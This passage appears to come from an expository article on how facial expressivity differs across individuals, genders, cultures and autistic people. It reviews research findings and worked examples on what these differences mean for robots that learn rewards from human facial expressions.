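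But the viewers in the 2008 experiment could hear what the speakers said, which helps a great deal when the subject is a death or a wedding. In a follow-up study, *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009) gave some viewers only the sound and others only the silent video. Accuracy was 0.31 with sound and 0.21 with video. A robot that relies on the face has the same kind of information as the viewers who saw only the silent video.

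When the stories were sad, those viewers read expressive speakers more accurately than less expressive ones, because expressive speakers showed more intense facial expressions and other nonverbal behavior. When the stories were happy, expressivity made no difference to the viewers' accuracy and had a correlation of only 0.01 with the intensity of the speaker's nonverbal behavior. Zaki and colleagues explain this by display rules, which are learned norms about which feelings to show, hide or exaggerate, and to whom. Nearly everyone learns to look pleased in company, so viewers can infer little about a person from a pleased face. However, the videos came from only eleven speakers, a small number for comparing different kinds of people.

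Lin, Simon and Gutsell (2024), in *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy*, found no such advantage for expressive people. They had 27 pairs of people tell each other face to face about a good and a bad experience, while coders counted their facial expressions. Speakers who showed more expressions were not significantly easier to judge, though listeners who showed more were better judges. The researchers had calculated that they needed 45 pairs to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

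These studies also define expressivity differently. Zaki and colleagues used a questionnaire in which people reported whether others could easily see what they were feeling. Kavanagh and colleagues and Lin and colleagues counted facial movements, and in their experiments the count did not predict how readable a person was to others. A robot's designer should therefore trust a face more when its movements change with events, not just because it moves more. People who label training videos should follow the same rule, since an annotator who feels sure about a lively face may be no more accurate about it.

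### Why a face may hardly move

A still face may belong to someone who feels little, someone who is hiding what they feel, or someone whose muscles respond too weakly for a camera to detect. Researchers can partly separate these cases with facial electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin and can detect contractions too faint to see. They usually place the electrodes over the corrugator, which draws the brows together, and the zygomaticus, which pulls up the corners of the mouth.

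| Reason for the still face | Reported feeling | Muscle activity | Visible movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels little | Weak | Little | Little |
| Suppresses the expression | Strong | Close to resting level | Little |
| Muscles respond weakly | Strong | Small but measurable | Little or none |

When a person feels little, the learner is right to infer a weak evaluation and needs no adjustment. The other two people have strong evaluations, and the learner gives them too little weight.

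People can suppress their expressions very effectively. *The simultaneous use of Emotional suppression and Situation selection to regulate emotions* reports an experiment in which negative pictures raised viewers' facial muscle activity to 151% of its level before the picture appeared, but only to 107% in comparable viewers who were asked to suppress any expression. For positive pictures, the figures were 156% and 103%. The instruction made no measurable difference in the first half second, but the reaction may hardly have started by then, so a robot would not necessarily catch the true reaction by looking early.

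*Regulation of positive and negative emotion*, which reviews earlier experiments, concludes that suppressing the expression of a negative feeling reduces the feeling only moderately or not at all, and increases activity in the heart and circulation. Someone who suppresses a feeling and someone who does not have it both show little facial muscle activity, so a researcher could not tell them apart using only electrodes on the face and would also have to ask them what they feel.

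Suppression seems to reduce both positive and negative expressions, which makes it more like a low gain than a shifted baseline. *Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads* found this in pairs of strangers working on a task together, which is similar to working with a robot. Unlike muscle weakness, suppression can depend on who else is present. The 2009 paper by Zaki and colleagues cites studies in which people smiled more and frowned less in company than alone, even in unpleasant situations. A robot that learned someone's gain while they were alone could therefore get it wrong when guests arrive.

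Some people habitually hold back their expressions more than others. *More than a face*, a review of nonverbal behavior in social anxiety, links the condition to lower expressivity, partly through the belief that showing emotion is bad. Other people have jobs that demand a particular expression. *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health* distinguishes between what people feel, what they display, and what their role requires them to display. A hotel receptionist who has to look friendly all day will probably also look friendly to a luggage robot that is blocking the door.

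When a person's facial muscles respond weakly, the person is not hiding anything, so encouraging them to relax or react freely will not help. The designer needs a more sensitive sensor or a different signal. Electrodes would be impractical to wear at home, but the distinction between a weak response and a hidden one is still useful because it shows what a camera cannot determine. If a person's face stays still, the robot cannot tell whether they are indifferent, so it should not record indifference.

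### Which movements differ between women and men

Many people believe that women are more expressive than men. The evidence is strongest for smiling. In *The Contingent Smile*, LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck (2003) combined the results of 162 research reports and found that women and girls smiled more than men and boys. The average effect was d = 0.41, which means that the average woman smiled about four tenths of a within-group standard deviation more than the average man.

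The size of the gap depends on the situation. Fischer and LaFrance (2015), in *What drives the smile and the tear*, review the evidence, including the 2003 analysis. The gap is small when men and women have the same role, such as teacher, or the same amount of power. It is largest among teenagers and young adults and small by middle age, and it is larger in American studies than in British ones. It also grows when people know that someone could be watching them, for instance through a video camera. A robot with a conspicuous camera might therefore create part of the gap that its designers have to correct.

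Other facial movements do not all follow the same pattern. In *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017) recorded 1,862 people in five countries through their own webcams as each watched ten ads. Men and women in the same country saw the same ads. The table gives the share of recordings in which each movement appeared.

| Movement | Women | Men |
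|---|---|---|
| Smile (AU12) | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Inner brow raise (AU1) | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Brow furrow (AU4) | 19.3% | 22.0% |

Women's smiles also lasted longer than men's, and their brow furrows were shorter. Outer brow raises (AU2) and lowered lip corners (AU15) appeared about equally often in both groups. Which group was more expressive therefore depended on the facial movement. A designer who assumed that women were more expressive overall, and so gave all their facial movements less weight, would cause the robot to underweight their frowns even more.

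These differences may have arisen because the women enjoyed the ads more, since the statistical models that McDuff and colleagues used do not account for how much each viewer liked them. But in one laboratory study that Fischer and LaFrance describe, women reacted to film clips with stronger positive and negative expressions than men, although both groups reported the same feelings. In another, women's frowning muscles responded more strongly to pictures of snakes, which both groups rated as equally unpleasant. This looks like a real difference in how strongly women and men express the same feelings, although the second result conflicts with the pattern for brow furrows in the ads. McDuff and colleagues point out that furrowed brows may also be a sign of concentration or confusion.

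Fan, Lam and Li (2021), in *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression*, used software to rate how broadly people smiled in 4,800 Flickr photographs labelled "happy". The lip corners rose slightly more in pictures of women than in pictures of men (d = 0.165), but there was no overall difference in how much the cheeks rose (AU6). Age made more difference than gender, mainly because children under four had the weakest smiles. Since people choose which photographs to post, and tend to smile for them, the study is better evidence about smiles for the camera than about spontaneous reactions.

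### The gap between groups and the spread within them

If smile intensity is normally distributed with the same spread in women and men, an effect of d = 0.165 means that a randomly chosen photograph of a woman shows a stronger smile than a randomly chosen photograph of a man 55% of the time. With d = 0.41, this rises to 61%. If there were no difference between the groups, it would be 50%.

A designer needs to know how much a piece of information improves a guess about a particular person. If the information has a correlation of r with the quantity being guessed, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times what it would be if the designer assumed that everyone was average. The table shows the results of applying this formula to the findings above, after converting each d to a correlation.

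| What the designer knows | Correlation | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The person's average in other conversations | 0.74 | 33% |
| The person's score at least four months earlier | 0.55 | 16% |
| The person's gender (amount of smiling) | 0.20 | 2% |
| The person's gender (smile intensity in photographs) | 0.08 | 0.3% |

The comparison is rough because the first two rows cover total facial movement and the last two cover only smiling. But a measurement of a person taken several months earlier still predicts their expressivity much better than their gender does. In the recordings by McDuff and colleagues, 74% of the women's and 80% of the men's contained no smile. A robot that attributed a man's serious face to his gender would overlook that most of the women's recordings had no smile either.

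Small average gaps can still lead to unequal treatment, particularly when a learner responds only to strong signals. If it counts only smiles as strong as the top 10% of men's, then with d = 0.41, about 19% of women's smiles would pass the same threshold. Designers therefore have good reason to compare results for women and men when testing a system, even though gender is a poor basis for adjusting it to a person.

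### What happens if smiles count as approval

Suppose a robot gives an action +1 for each smile and −1 for each furrowed brow. Applied to the recordings of people watching ads, this rule would give the average ad about +0.07 from women and −0.02 from men. The robot would infer that women liked the ads overall and men did not, based on a difference in facial habits that may have nothing to do with the ads.

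The rule would be wrong about many individuals too. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review that argues for research on spontaneous expressions, says that people are more likely to smile when they are happy, but that the link between expression and feeling is weak and variable. In the video calls that Kavanagh and colleagues recorded, people smiled about as much when the woman was demanding 80% of the money as when they were chatting pleasantly, although they reported disapproving of her offer. In the larger set of calls, smiling expressions took up 40% of the time on average, but some people smiled through most of the conversation and others hardly at all (the standard deviation was 24 percentage points).

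According to Fischer and LaFrance, how much women smile is less closely related to the strength of their positive feelings than it is for men, presumably because women smile for more reasons. The difference in how much women and men smile can grow when feelings are strongly negative, since people expect women to calm and soothe others. If this also happens after a robot breaks a glass, the robot may mistake a woman's smile to ease the tension for praise. The robot can misread men's smiles too. In one study, men watching very distressing videos reported more negative feelings than women and also smiled more, especially with others present.

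In an invented example, two people watch a robot succeed and fail equally often, and the robot records 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile.

| Teacher | Smiles after successes | Smiles after failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles mainly at successes | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Smiles at everything | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

The second teacher has no influence on what the robot does, because every action earns the same 0.70 from them. If the two teachers disagree about when it should vacuum, the robot will follow the first teacher's preference. Yet the second teacher appears more satisfied on average, and the robot records a higher reward when it fails with them than when it succeeds with the first. The steady reward also works like a positive baseline, so a robot that adds up rewards may learn to prolong its visits to someone who is merely being polite.

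A designer who looked only at average rewards would miss this problem. To detect it, the designer can compare each person's smiles after events already known to be good or bad for that person. With twenty events of each kind, the first teacher's difference of 40 percentage points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The second teacher's smiles would show no consistent difference, so the robot would have to use other movements, such as frowns. But a robot that learned from frowns alone would probably register more negative feedback from men.

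## Differences between cultures

People learn as they grow up when to show a feeling and when to hide it, and these habits vary from place to place. A robot that learned from faces in Chicago may therefore misjudge people in Osaka. If people in both cities make the same expressions at different strengths, the designers can rescale the robot's readings. If the same expression means different things, the designers need new training data from Osaka.

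### Display rules

Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the idea of display rules in 1969. In their theory, everyone has the same facial expressions for a few basic emotions, and each culture teaches its members rules for managing those expressions around other people. According to Matsumoto's *Culture and Emotional Expression*, a person can show a feeling unchanged or manage its expression in one of the ways listed in the table, which also gives the effect of each on the face model used earlier.

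| What the person does | Effect on the face model |
|---|---|
| Shows less than they feel | Lower gain |
| Shows more than they feel | Higher gain |
| Shows nothing | Gain of zero |
| Adds a second expression that comments on the first | An extra movement for the mapping to interpret |
| Covers the feeling with a different expression | Wrong mapping, such as a smile for annoyance |

Rescaling can correct only for people who show less or more than they feel.

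### The Japanese and American film viewers

The classic evidence for display rules comes from Friesen's 1972 doctoral dissertation, which Ekman supervised. Japanese and American students watched stressful films while researchers secretly recorded their faces. When they watched alone, the two groups reacted much alike. According to Matsumoto, the frequencies of the different emotional expressions in the two groups correlated at 0.88. In the usual account, when an experimenter then joined them, the Japanese students smiled more than the Americans did. In Matsumoto's interpretation, they had learned to mask negative feelings in front of someone of higher status.

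Crivelli and Fridlund, in *Inside-Out*, object that this account leaves out part of the experiment. They report that Friesen's students watched alone, then with an experimenter present, and finally while an interviewer questioned them during a replay. Japanese and American faces differed only during the interview. Ekman replied in 2017 that the interview came second and that the difference appeared afterwards, when the students watched with the experimenter present. Crivelli and Fridlund say Friesen's dissertation contradicts him. They are long-standing critics of Ekman's theory, but in both versions one of the two social conditions produced no difference, so the presence of another person was not enough to make the Japanese students mask their feelings.

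The order of the conditions matters for robots because a robot that asks "Was that all right?" is more like an interviewer than a silent companion. If Crivelli and Fridlund are right, a talking robot could prompt polite smiles that a quiet one would not, although the experiment did not test reactions to robots.

The experiment also needs a condition in which display rules have no effect, but Ekman wrote in 1997 that some people may follow display rules even when they are alone. A designer therefore can't assume that a recording of someone alone shows their unmanaged reaction.

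The two groups may also have felt differently about the films. According to Matsumoto, culture affects both which events people respond to and how they manage the response. If a delivery robot rolls indoors with dirty wheels, people who take their shoes off at the door may mind more than people who don't. Their stronger frowns would then be accurate feedback, and a designer who adjusted for them as a difference in expressivity would discard a real complaint.

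These possibilities make it easy to use display rules to explain away any unexpected result. *Social regulation of emotion* criticizes emotion researchers for often invoking display rules only after a prediction has failed. A designer who attributes a robot's poor results to people hiding their disapproval should be able to predict when they will hide it, for example when a guest is in the room, and then test that prediction.

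### What people think they should show

Matsumoto, Yoo and Fontaine (2008), in *Mapping Expressive Differences Around the World*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries about how someone should handle different feelings around different people. Respondents generally favored more expression toward members of their own group than toward outsiders. Those from individualistic cultures, which put the individual's wishes ahead of the group's, favored more expression overall than those from collectivistic cultures, which do the reverse.

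Crivelli and Fridlund point out that such surveys measure what people believe is proper, while the original theory concerned what happens on the face. The survey can suggest where a robot's designers should look for differences, but it does not measure anyone's gain. The finding about outsiders also makes it important to know how people classify a robot, which the survey didn't cover. If they treat it as a stranger at first and as part of the household later, their faces could become livelier over the first few months even if the robot works no better than before.

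Country averages also hide differences among the people who live there. Matsumoto and Kupperbusch (2001) compared more collectivistic European Americans with more individualistic ones. As Matsumoto describes the results, the collectivistic participants masked both negative and positive feelings in front of a higher-status experimenter, while the individualistic participants did not mask negative feelings. A robot that applied one "American" setting to all of them would have misjudged some of them.

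### How company changes expressions

In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues (2016) directly observed the faces of eight-year-olds in the Netherlands and China. The children played a number-guessing game against a computer, either alone or with a friend. The researchers had rigged the last card so that every child won some rounds and lost others. A trained coder rated how much 65 children raised their cheeks (AU6) and lip corners (AU12), scoring each movement from 0 to 5. The researchers added the two scores to measure how strongly a child smiled.

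| Children | Outcome | Alone | With a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Win | 2.21 | 2.73 |
| Dutch | Loss | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| Chinese | Win | 0.62 | 4.65 |
| Chinese | Loss | 0.62 | 3.40 |

Playing in pairs rather than alone made the Chinese children's smiles much stronger but left the Dutch children's about the same. The Dutch children appeared more expressive than the Chinese children when alone but less expressive in pairs, so no single correction for "Chinese children" would suit both situations.

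The outcome of the game had no significant effect on whether the children smiled. A robot that took smiles as approval would have learned more about whether a friend was there than about how the round had gone. Mui and colleagues did not ask the children how they felt, so the children may have smiled more with a friend partly because the game was more fun. The groups were also small, with only 13 Chinese children playing alone.

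In *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*, people watched amusing and frightening scenes with a friend, relative or partner. Their company did not affect positive and negative expressions differently. The researchers suggest that people may smile more and frown less in company only when they are with strangers. If so, testing a robot only among family members could miss the effect of a visitor.

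### Which differences are well supported

In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of how people make facial expressions, which researchers have studied much less than how people recognize them. Their main conclusion is that cultures differ less in spontaneous expressions than in posed ones.

Studies have found that spontaneous expressions of emotions such as happiness, sadness and fear are largely alike across cultures but vary in strength and frequency. People from collectivistic cultures, particularly in East Asia, tended to tone down their expressions more than people from individualistic ones. In the largest study, 740,984 people in 12 countries watched advertisements, and those in individualistic countries furrowed their brows more. A robot that treats furrowed brows as a sign of disapproval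 would therefore receive more negative feedback from those countries, even if everyone liked its work equally.

People from individualistic countries are not always more expressive. Athletes from these countries showed weaker signs of shame after losing than athletes from collectivistic ones, and one study found that Japanese babies raised their brows more than American babies. A robot designer who assumed that every Japanese expression was a weaker version of an American one would get some facial movements wrong.

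Cultural differences in expression also depend on timing. Matsumoto describes a study of judo medalists and fifth-place finishers from 35 countries at the 2004 Olympics, whose expressions at the end of the deciding match did not differ significantly by region. According to Gallant and colleagues, a later analysis of the same athletes found that those from collectivistic cultures masked their feelings more, but only in the few seconds after their first reaction. A robot might therefore read people from different cultures more evenly if it focused on the start of a reaction. But losing an Olympic final provokes a much stronger reaction than seeing a robot fold a towel badly, and people may suppress a milder reaction before it shows.

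Some display rules seem to be shared. None of the silver medalists smiled when they lost the final, but nearly all the medalists smiled at the ceremony, with no significant difference between regions. A robot that presents someone with a finished task may get the same kind of ceremonial smile in any country.

Many of the studies compared East Asians with North Americans or Western Europeans, so these conclusions are less firm for other groups. Gallant and colleagues also warn that researchers often treat nationality as if it were culture. Their review summarized the studies one by one without combining effect sizes, so it supports the general direction of the differences better than any particular correction for them.

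Ancestry is also a poor guide to expressivity. One study in the review showed pictures and presented smells to three-year-old girls, and those adopted from China into American families made more disgusted expressions than those living in China. A robot that adjusted its readings by guessing people's culture from their appearance would have treated the two groups the same.

### Expressive dialects and the in-group advantage

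Posed expressions vary more. Researchers compare this variation to dialects or accents, because people in different places make recognizably similar expressions with local additions. In one study that Gallant and colleagues reviewed, people in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed 22 emotions. The core movements were consistent, but the researchers counted 104 cultural accents. Indian participants often puckered their lips with the mouth open for positive emotions, and Chinese participants often lowered their heads for negative ones. In a comparison of people from Quebec and Gabon, the poses differed more for emotions that arise mainly between people, such as anger and shame, than for disgust and fear.

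A robot trained on acted expressions may therefore learn culturally specific features that matter less when people react spontaneously. The opposite mistake can occur when people exaggerate their expressions for the robot, as some visitors to the NEMO museum did. Software trained in their country may recognize the exaggerated expressions more accurately, and software trained elsewhere less accurately.

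People recognize expressions more accurately when the person making them is from their own cultural group, which is called the in-group advantage. Gallant and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found this advantage for many emotions. Software can have the same problem, because a model trained on annotators' labels learns the annotators' mistakes about unfamiliar groups.

Matsumoto doubts that dialects matter much for spontaneous expressions. Americans, immigrants to the United States, Japanese and British observers judged photographs of the Olympic athletes. The four groups largely agreed on which expressions were easy to identify, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.97 for photographs taken at the end of the match. Expressions closer to the textbook pattern were easier for every group. Matsumoto argues that if each culture had its own dialect, closeness to one pattern should have helped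 some groups more than others. However, the "correct" answers came mainly from a coding dictionary built on the theory that expressions are universal. The athletes did not report their feelings at the moment of the photograph, so the high agreement could partly reflect shared ideas about what a sad or happy face looks like.

Annotators who agree about the emotion can also disagree about its strength. *Emotion perception across cultures* reports that Americans consistently rate the same expressions as more intense than Japanese raters do. Ratings also depend on whether the question is about the expression or the feeling behind it. In Matsumoto, Kasri and Kooken (1999), *American–Japanese Cultural Differences in Judgements of Expression Intensity and Subjective Experience*, Americans saw more intensity in the display itself, whereas Japanese observers inferred more intense feeling behind it.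 If a team asks annotators in Texas how strong an expression looks and annotators in Tokyo how strongly the person feels, it can't safely combine their labels. Even with the same question, the effect of the annotators' culture could be mistaken for a difference between the people in the videos.

### A model trained in one country and tested in another

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) directly tested what happens when software from one country is used in another. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes, animals and other subjects. After each video, participants chose from 34 emotions and rated how strongly they felt each one. The 1,332 participants who answered in English were mostly from North America and Europe, and another 61 answered in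 Japanese.

The researchers described each recording with 102 numbers. Of these, 42 came from American annotators, who marked the emotions they saw in the face, and 60 came from a neural network trained on the judgments of English speakers in India. The researchers then used a linear model to predict the average experience a video produced in a country from viewers' average facial expressions. They summarized experience as 21 kinds of emotion. They tested each model on videos it had not been trained on and adjusted the correlations to estimate what they would be with large samples.

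Within a country, the predictions were good, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Then the researchers moved each model to the other country. They did this once with the original numbers and once after normalizing them within each country:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is one of the 102 numbers, m is its average in that country and s is its standard deviation there.

| Trained in | Tested in | Original numbers | Normalized | Model trained where it was tested |
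|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The American model was useless in Japan until the researchers normalized the data. Its performance then came fairly close to that of a model trained in Japan. The Japanese model's performance dropped less when it was used in the United States, and normalization improved it less. The reason for this difference is unclear.

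Cowen and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the countries to intensity. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in the United States, Canada and Europe than in Japan, while the few that were stronger in Japan were stronger by no more than 15%. The Western participants' faces also physically moved more, so the gap didn't come only from how American annotators saw Japanese faces. Normalization made almost no difference to comparisons among the United States, Canada, Britain, Poland, Portugal and the other European countries, which suggests that moving a model from Boston to Warsaw would cause much less trouble than moving it to Osaka.

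Differences in intensity can involve both the baseline of each facial movement and its gain, or how strongly it responds. If every facial movement in Japan had been weaker by the same factor, a linear model would still have ranked the videos in the same order for any one emotion. The correlation's fall to 0.01 therefore suggests that some movements were much weaker in Japan while others hardly differed. Different baselines could also have lowered the correlation, because it pooled 21 kinds of emotion. Normalization corrects baseline and gain together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A designer should correct both for each facial movement separately, rather than rely on a single setting for Japan.

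Normalization worked in this experiment partly because people in both countries watched the same videos. When people use a robot in daily life, their experiences with it may differ between countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's evaluations of a robot average 0 in one country and −1 in another, because it works badly in that country's smaller kitchens. If the learner subtracts each country's average expression, both populations will appear equally satisfied, and the evidence of the problem with the kitchens will be lost. Subtracting one person's average expression to adjust the learner to that person carries the same risk.

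### How much the experiment can support

The Japanese results depend on only 61 people, who watched an average of 274 videos each, compared with 31 in the English-language group, so one person with an unusually still face could noticeably change the Japanese average. A larger Japanese sample might change the figure of 0.67 considerably. About seven in ten of the Japanese participants who gave their gender were men, compared with just over half of the English-language group, so part of the gap may not be cultural.

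The reactions were also not fully spontaneous. Participants in early trials said they suppressed their expressions, so the researchers told everyone in the main study to use their faces expressively and react in a way that others could understand. This instruction probably made the faces easier to read, but it may also have overridden display rules more in one country than in the other. Participants also watched alone, which is very different from seeing one's own robot spill soup in front of guests.

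Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, which sells expression analysis and so benefits from evidence that facial expressions have similar meanings around the world. The results may still be correct, but independent researchers should repeat the transfer test before a robot maker relies on it.

The high correlations hold for averages over many people, which is the most important limitation for a robot. When Cowen and colleagues used a single recording, the correlation with the average experience of people in the same country was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. The models were trained in the same country, so much uncertainty remains even without a cultural mismatch.

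The researchers also estimated that a single recording captured 14.5% of the useful variation in the country's average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. By their formula for larger groups, a robot would need about 6 American or 32 Japanese viewers of the same event to capture half of that variation. A robot might have 32 viewers in a museum, but not in a kitchen.

Part of the reason is that people feel differently about the same video. Of the variation in reported experience that facial expressions could explain, 70% was tied to individuals' own experiences, so other people's faces could not account for it. This is encouraging for a robot that serves one person, since that person's face carries information that a national average doesn't. But facial expressions left much of the variation in what people reported unexplained.

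A reward learner also needs to know whether an event was good or bad, which differs slightly from what the model predicted. Japanese and English-speaking participants agreed closely on which videos were amusing, frightening or sad, with correlations above 0.9, but their ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the videos made them feel correlated at only 0.74. A robot that correctly recognizes amusement in both groups could therefore still be wrong to assign it the same reward in each.

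### Different strengths or different meanings

Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who coauthored the study, hold that expressions mean much the same everywhere and that cultures differ mainly in how strongly people show them. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others argue that the same movement can mean very different things in different cultures and situations. Experiments by Rachael Jack support the idea of cultural differences. According to Crivelli and Fridlund, this line of research reconstructs what people expect an expression to look like, and European and East Asian students had different expectations.

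Normalization raised the American model's result in Japan from 0.01 to 0.67. This is strong evidence against a complete difference in what expressions mean, because normalization should hardly help in that case. If expressions differed only in strength, normalization should make an imported model as good as a local one, but gaps of 0.13 in Japan and 0.09 in the United States remain. Some differences in meaning could explain these gaps, as could imperfect normalization or small samples.

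Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) reports that people use similar expressions in similar social situations around the world. *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2018) analyzed images and videos from the internet. According to Gallant and colleagues, the researchers found that only eight of the 16,384 facial configurations people could in theory produce were specific to some cultures. However, neither result shows what the people in the images and videos felt, and internet images mix spontaneous and posed expressions.

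The evidence for shared meanings also has limits. Cowen and colleagues described every face with emotion categories from English-speaking annotators. If Japanese viewers made a subtle movement that these annotators did not notice or had no word for, the model could not use it. The researchers acknowledge this and say they designed the analysis to find similarities. Their participants had webcams and used online job sites, and may have grown up with many of the same films. Crivelli and Fridlund cite studies in small-scale African and Melanesian societies in which people did not match faces to emotions as Ekman's theory predicts. Those studies tested recognition, so they don't contradict the transfer result, but they are a reason not to extend it to every population.

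Jack's results and Cowen's can both be right, since Jack's concern what observers expect to see and Cowen's concern what people's faces do. For a robot, Jack's results are most relevant to annotation, because annotators may label a spontaneous expression according to a local stereotype. Cowen's results are relevant to whether a learner can use the same mapping in two countries once it has the right labels.

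The two views predict different errors when a learner moves between countries. Suppose people in one country have a gain of 1 and people in another have a gain of 0.625, so the first group's expressions are 60% stronger. Both countries have a baseline of 0 and noise of 1. As in the earlier examples, a failure is worth −2, and the learner flags one when the expression is more than halfway from the baseline to the value the learner expects for a failure.

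| Trained on | Used with | Failures flagged | Neutral events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong expressions | Weak expressions | 60% | 16% |
| Strong expressions | Weak expressions, rescaled | 73% | 27% |
| Weak expressions | Strong expressions | 92% | 27% |
| Weak expressions | Strong expressions, rescaled | 84% | 16% |

A learner misses complaints when it is used in a country where people's expressions are weaker than where it was trained. Where expressions are stronger, it raises false alarms and mistakes mild annoyance for serious displeasure. It would flag an event worth −1 in 65% of cases there, compared with 50% for a learner trained locally. Rescaling gives each learner the same results as a local one.

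If expressions have different meanings across cultures, the learner may treat embarrassment as pleasure or concentration as anger. Like the earlier learner that mistook frustrated smiles for approval, it needs a new mapping from expressions to meanings, which requires correct local labels. But some confusions would do little harm. Gallant and colleagues describe a study in which Chinese participants' expressions of anger and disgust were less distinct from each other than those of Dutch participants. A robot that only needs to know whether it has done something wrong could confuse those two emotions and still learn correctly.

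Designers can repeat the transfer test on their own system to find out whether an imported model misjudges how strongly local people express reactions or what their facial movements mean. They need recordings of local people reacting to events whose value to those people is known. They can then compare the imported model, the same model after normalization, and a model trained locally. If normalization closes most of the gap with the local model, the main problem was expression strength. If the local model is still much better, the imported model's mapping is probably wrong for some movements. The test needs to include people both alone and in company, because a model can read people correctly when they are alone and still mistake a host's polite smile for approval.

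## Autistic people's facial expressions and how others read them

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and often involves narrow interests and repetitive behavior. Clinicians have described autistic people's faces as flat, but also as exaggerated. On average, autistic people's expressions seem to be about as strong as other people's. The bigger differences are in when expressions appear and which facial movements make them up, so a robot's designer couldn't correct for them just by amplifying the signal.

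### Frequency and strength

*Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Trevisan, 2018) combined the results of 39 studies that compared 684 autistic people with 674 others. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. A negative g means the autistic group scored lower, and for reaction time a positive g means it reacted more slowly.

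| What the studies measured | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often or how long expressions appeared | −0.38 | −0.70 to −0.07 |
| Intensity | −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.09 |
| Reaction time | 0.09 | −0.29 to 0.47 |
| Accuracy of posed expressions | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.15 |
| Accuracy of automatic mimicry | −0.55 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| How natural expressions looked to observers | −1.03 | −1.33 to −0.73 |
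| Fit with the social situation | −1.27 | −1.93 to −0.60 |

Trevisan pooled frequency with duration, so the analysis can't show whether autistic people made fewer expressions or briefer ones. The two groups' scores also overlap a great deal. If scores are normally distributed, a g of −0.38 means that a randomly chosen autistic person would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group 39% of the time.

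A robot needs a different correction for people who react less often than for people who react more weakly. Suppose one teacher's face shows −2 after every failure, while another's shows −2 after half of the failures and 0 after the rest. The second teacher's average is −1, so a robot that calibrates on averages would assume this teacher's expressions are half as strong (a gain of 0.5) and divide every reading by 0.5. It would then score the visible reactions as −4 and the missing ones as 0, when every failure should score −2. The robot would do better to estimate how often this person reacts at all. If failures and neutral events are equally common, and the person never reacts to neutral events, there is a one in three chance that the robot has just failed when the person's face is still.

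The results for frequency and intensity come largely from different studies, so the meta-analysis doesn't prove that real people follow this pattern. Most of the frequency studies observed children, often at play. The intensity studies mainly used laboratory tasks, such as posing an expression or reacting to a smell or a puff of air.

Age and intellectual disability account for some of the differences. Across all seven measures, the average gap was 0.73 in studies of autistic people with an intellectual disability and 0.20 in studies of those without one. It was also smaller in studies that matched the groups on both age and intellectual ability (0.18) than in studies that matched them on only one (0.49).

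Trevisan describes a study in which autistic children shared fewer expressions with their mothers but were more likely to look happy while absorbed in their own activity. A robot that counted only smiles aimed at it could miss much of what such a child enjoyed.

### Autistic adults with very expressive faces

Even if autistic people's expressions are on average about as intense as everyone else's, some autistic people could have very still faces and others very lively ones. Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues (2022) looked for such subgroups in *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production*. They filmed 27 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults looking at emotional photographs and rating how closely their feelings matched those of the person shown. Software scored each face's expressiveness from 0 to 100, and an algorithm then sorted each group into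 two clusters of people with similar scores.

| Group | Less expressive cluster | More expressive cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 19 people, median 6.6 | 8 people, median 40.1 |
| Non-autistic | 39 people, median 2.8 | 18 people, median 26.0 |

In both the autistic and non-autistic groups, about three in ten adults fell into the smaller, more expressive cluster. The researchers compared only the larger clusters because the smaller ones were less stable. Within the larger clusters, the autistic adults were more expressive than the non-autistic adults (p = 0.03), and their expressions matched the mood of the pictures just as often.

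The clusters may not be distinct types of people, because the eight very expressive autistic adults were only loosely similar to one another and could be the upper end of a continuous range. The software's scores also reflect how likely a human coder would be to see each movement, which is not quite the same as how large the movement is. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic faces generally show little expression, and a robot that amplified every autistic person's expressions would exaggerate what many of these adults felt.

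A designer also could not have picked out the expressive people from their clinical records, because in the larger autistic cluster, expressiveness had almost no relation to the severity of a person's autism. More expressive people in that cluster tended to be less accurate at naming the emotions in the pictures. Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues suggest that some of the movement may have come from concentration or worry about a difficult task. A person trying to work out what a robot is doing might move their face for the same reasons, and the robot could mistake the movement for disapproval.

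### Alexithymia

Some differences that people attribute to autism may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Non-autistic people can have it too, but it is common among autistic people. Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015) report in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* that about half of autistic people have severe alexithymia.

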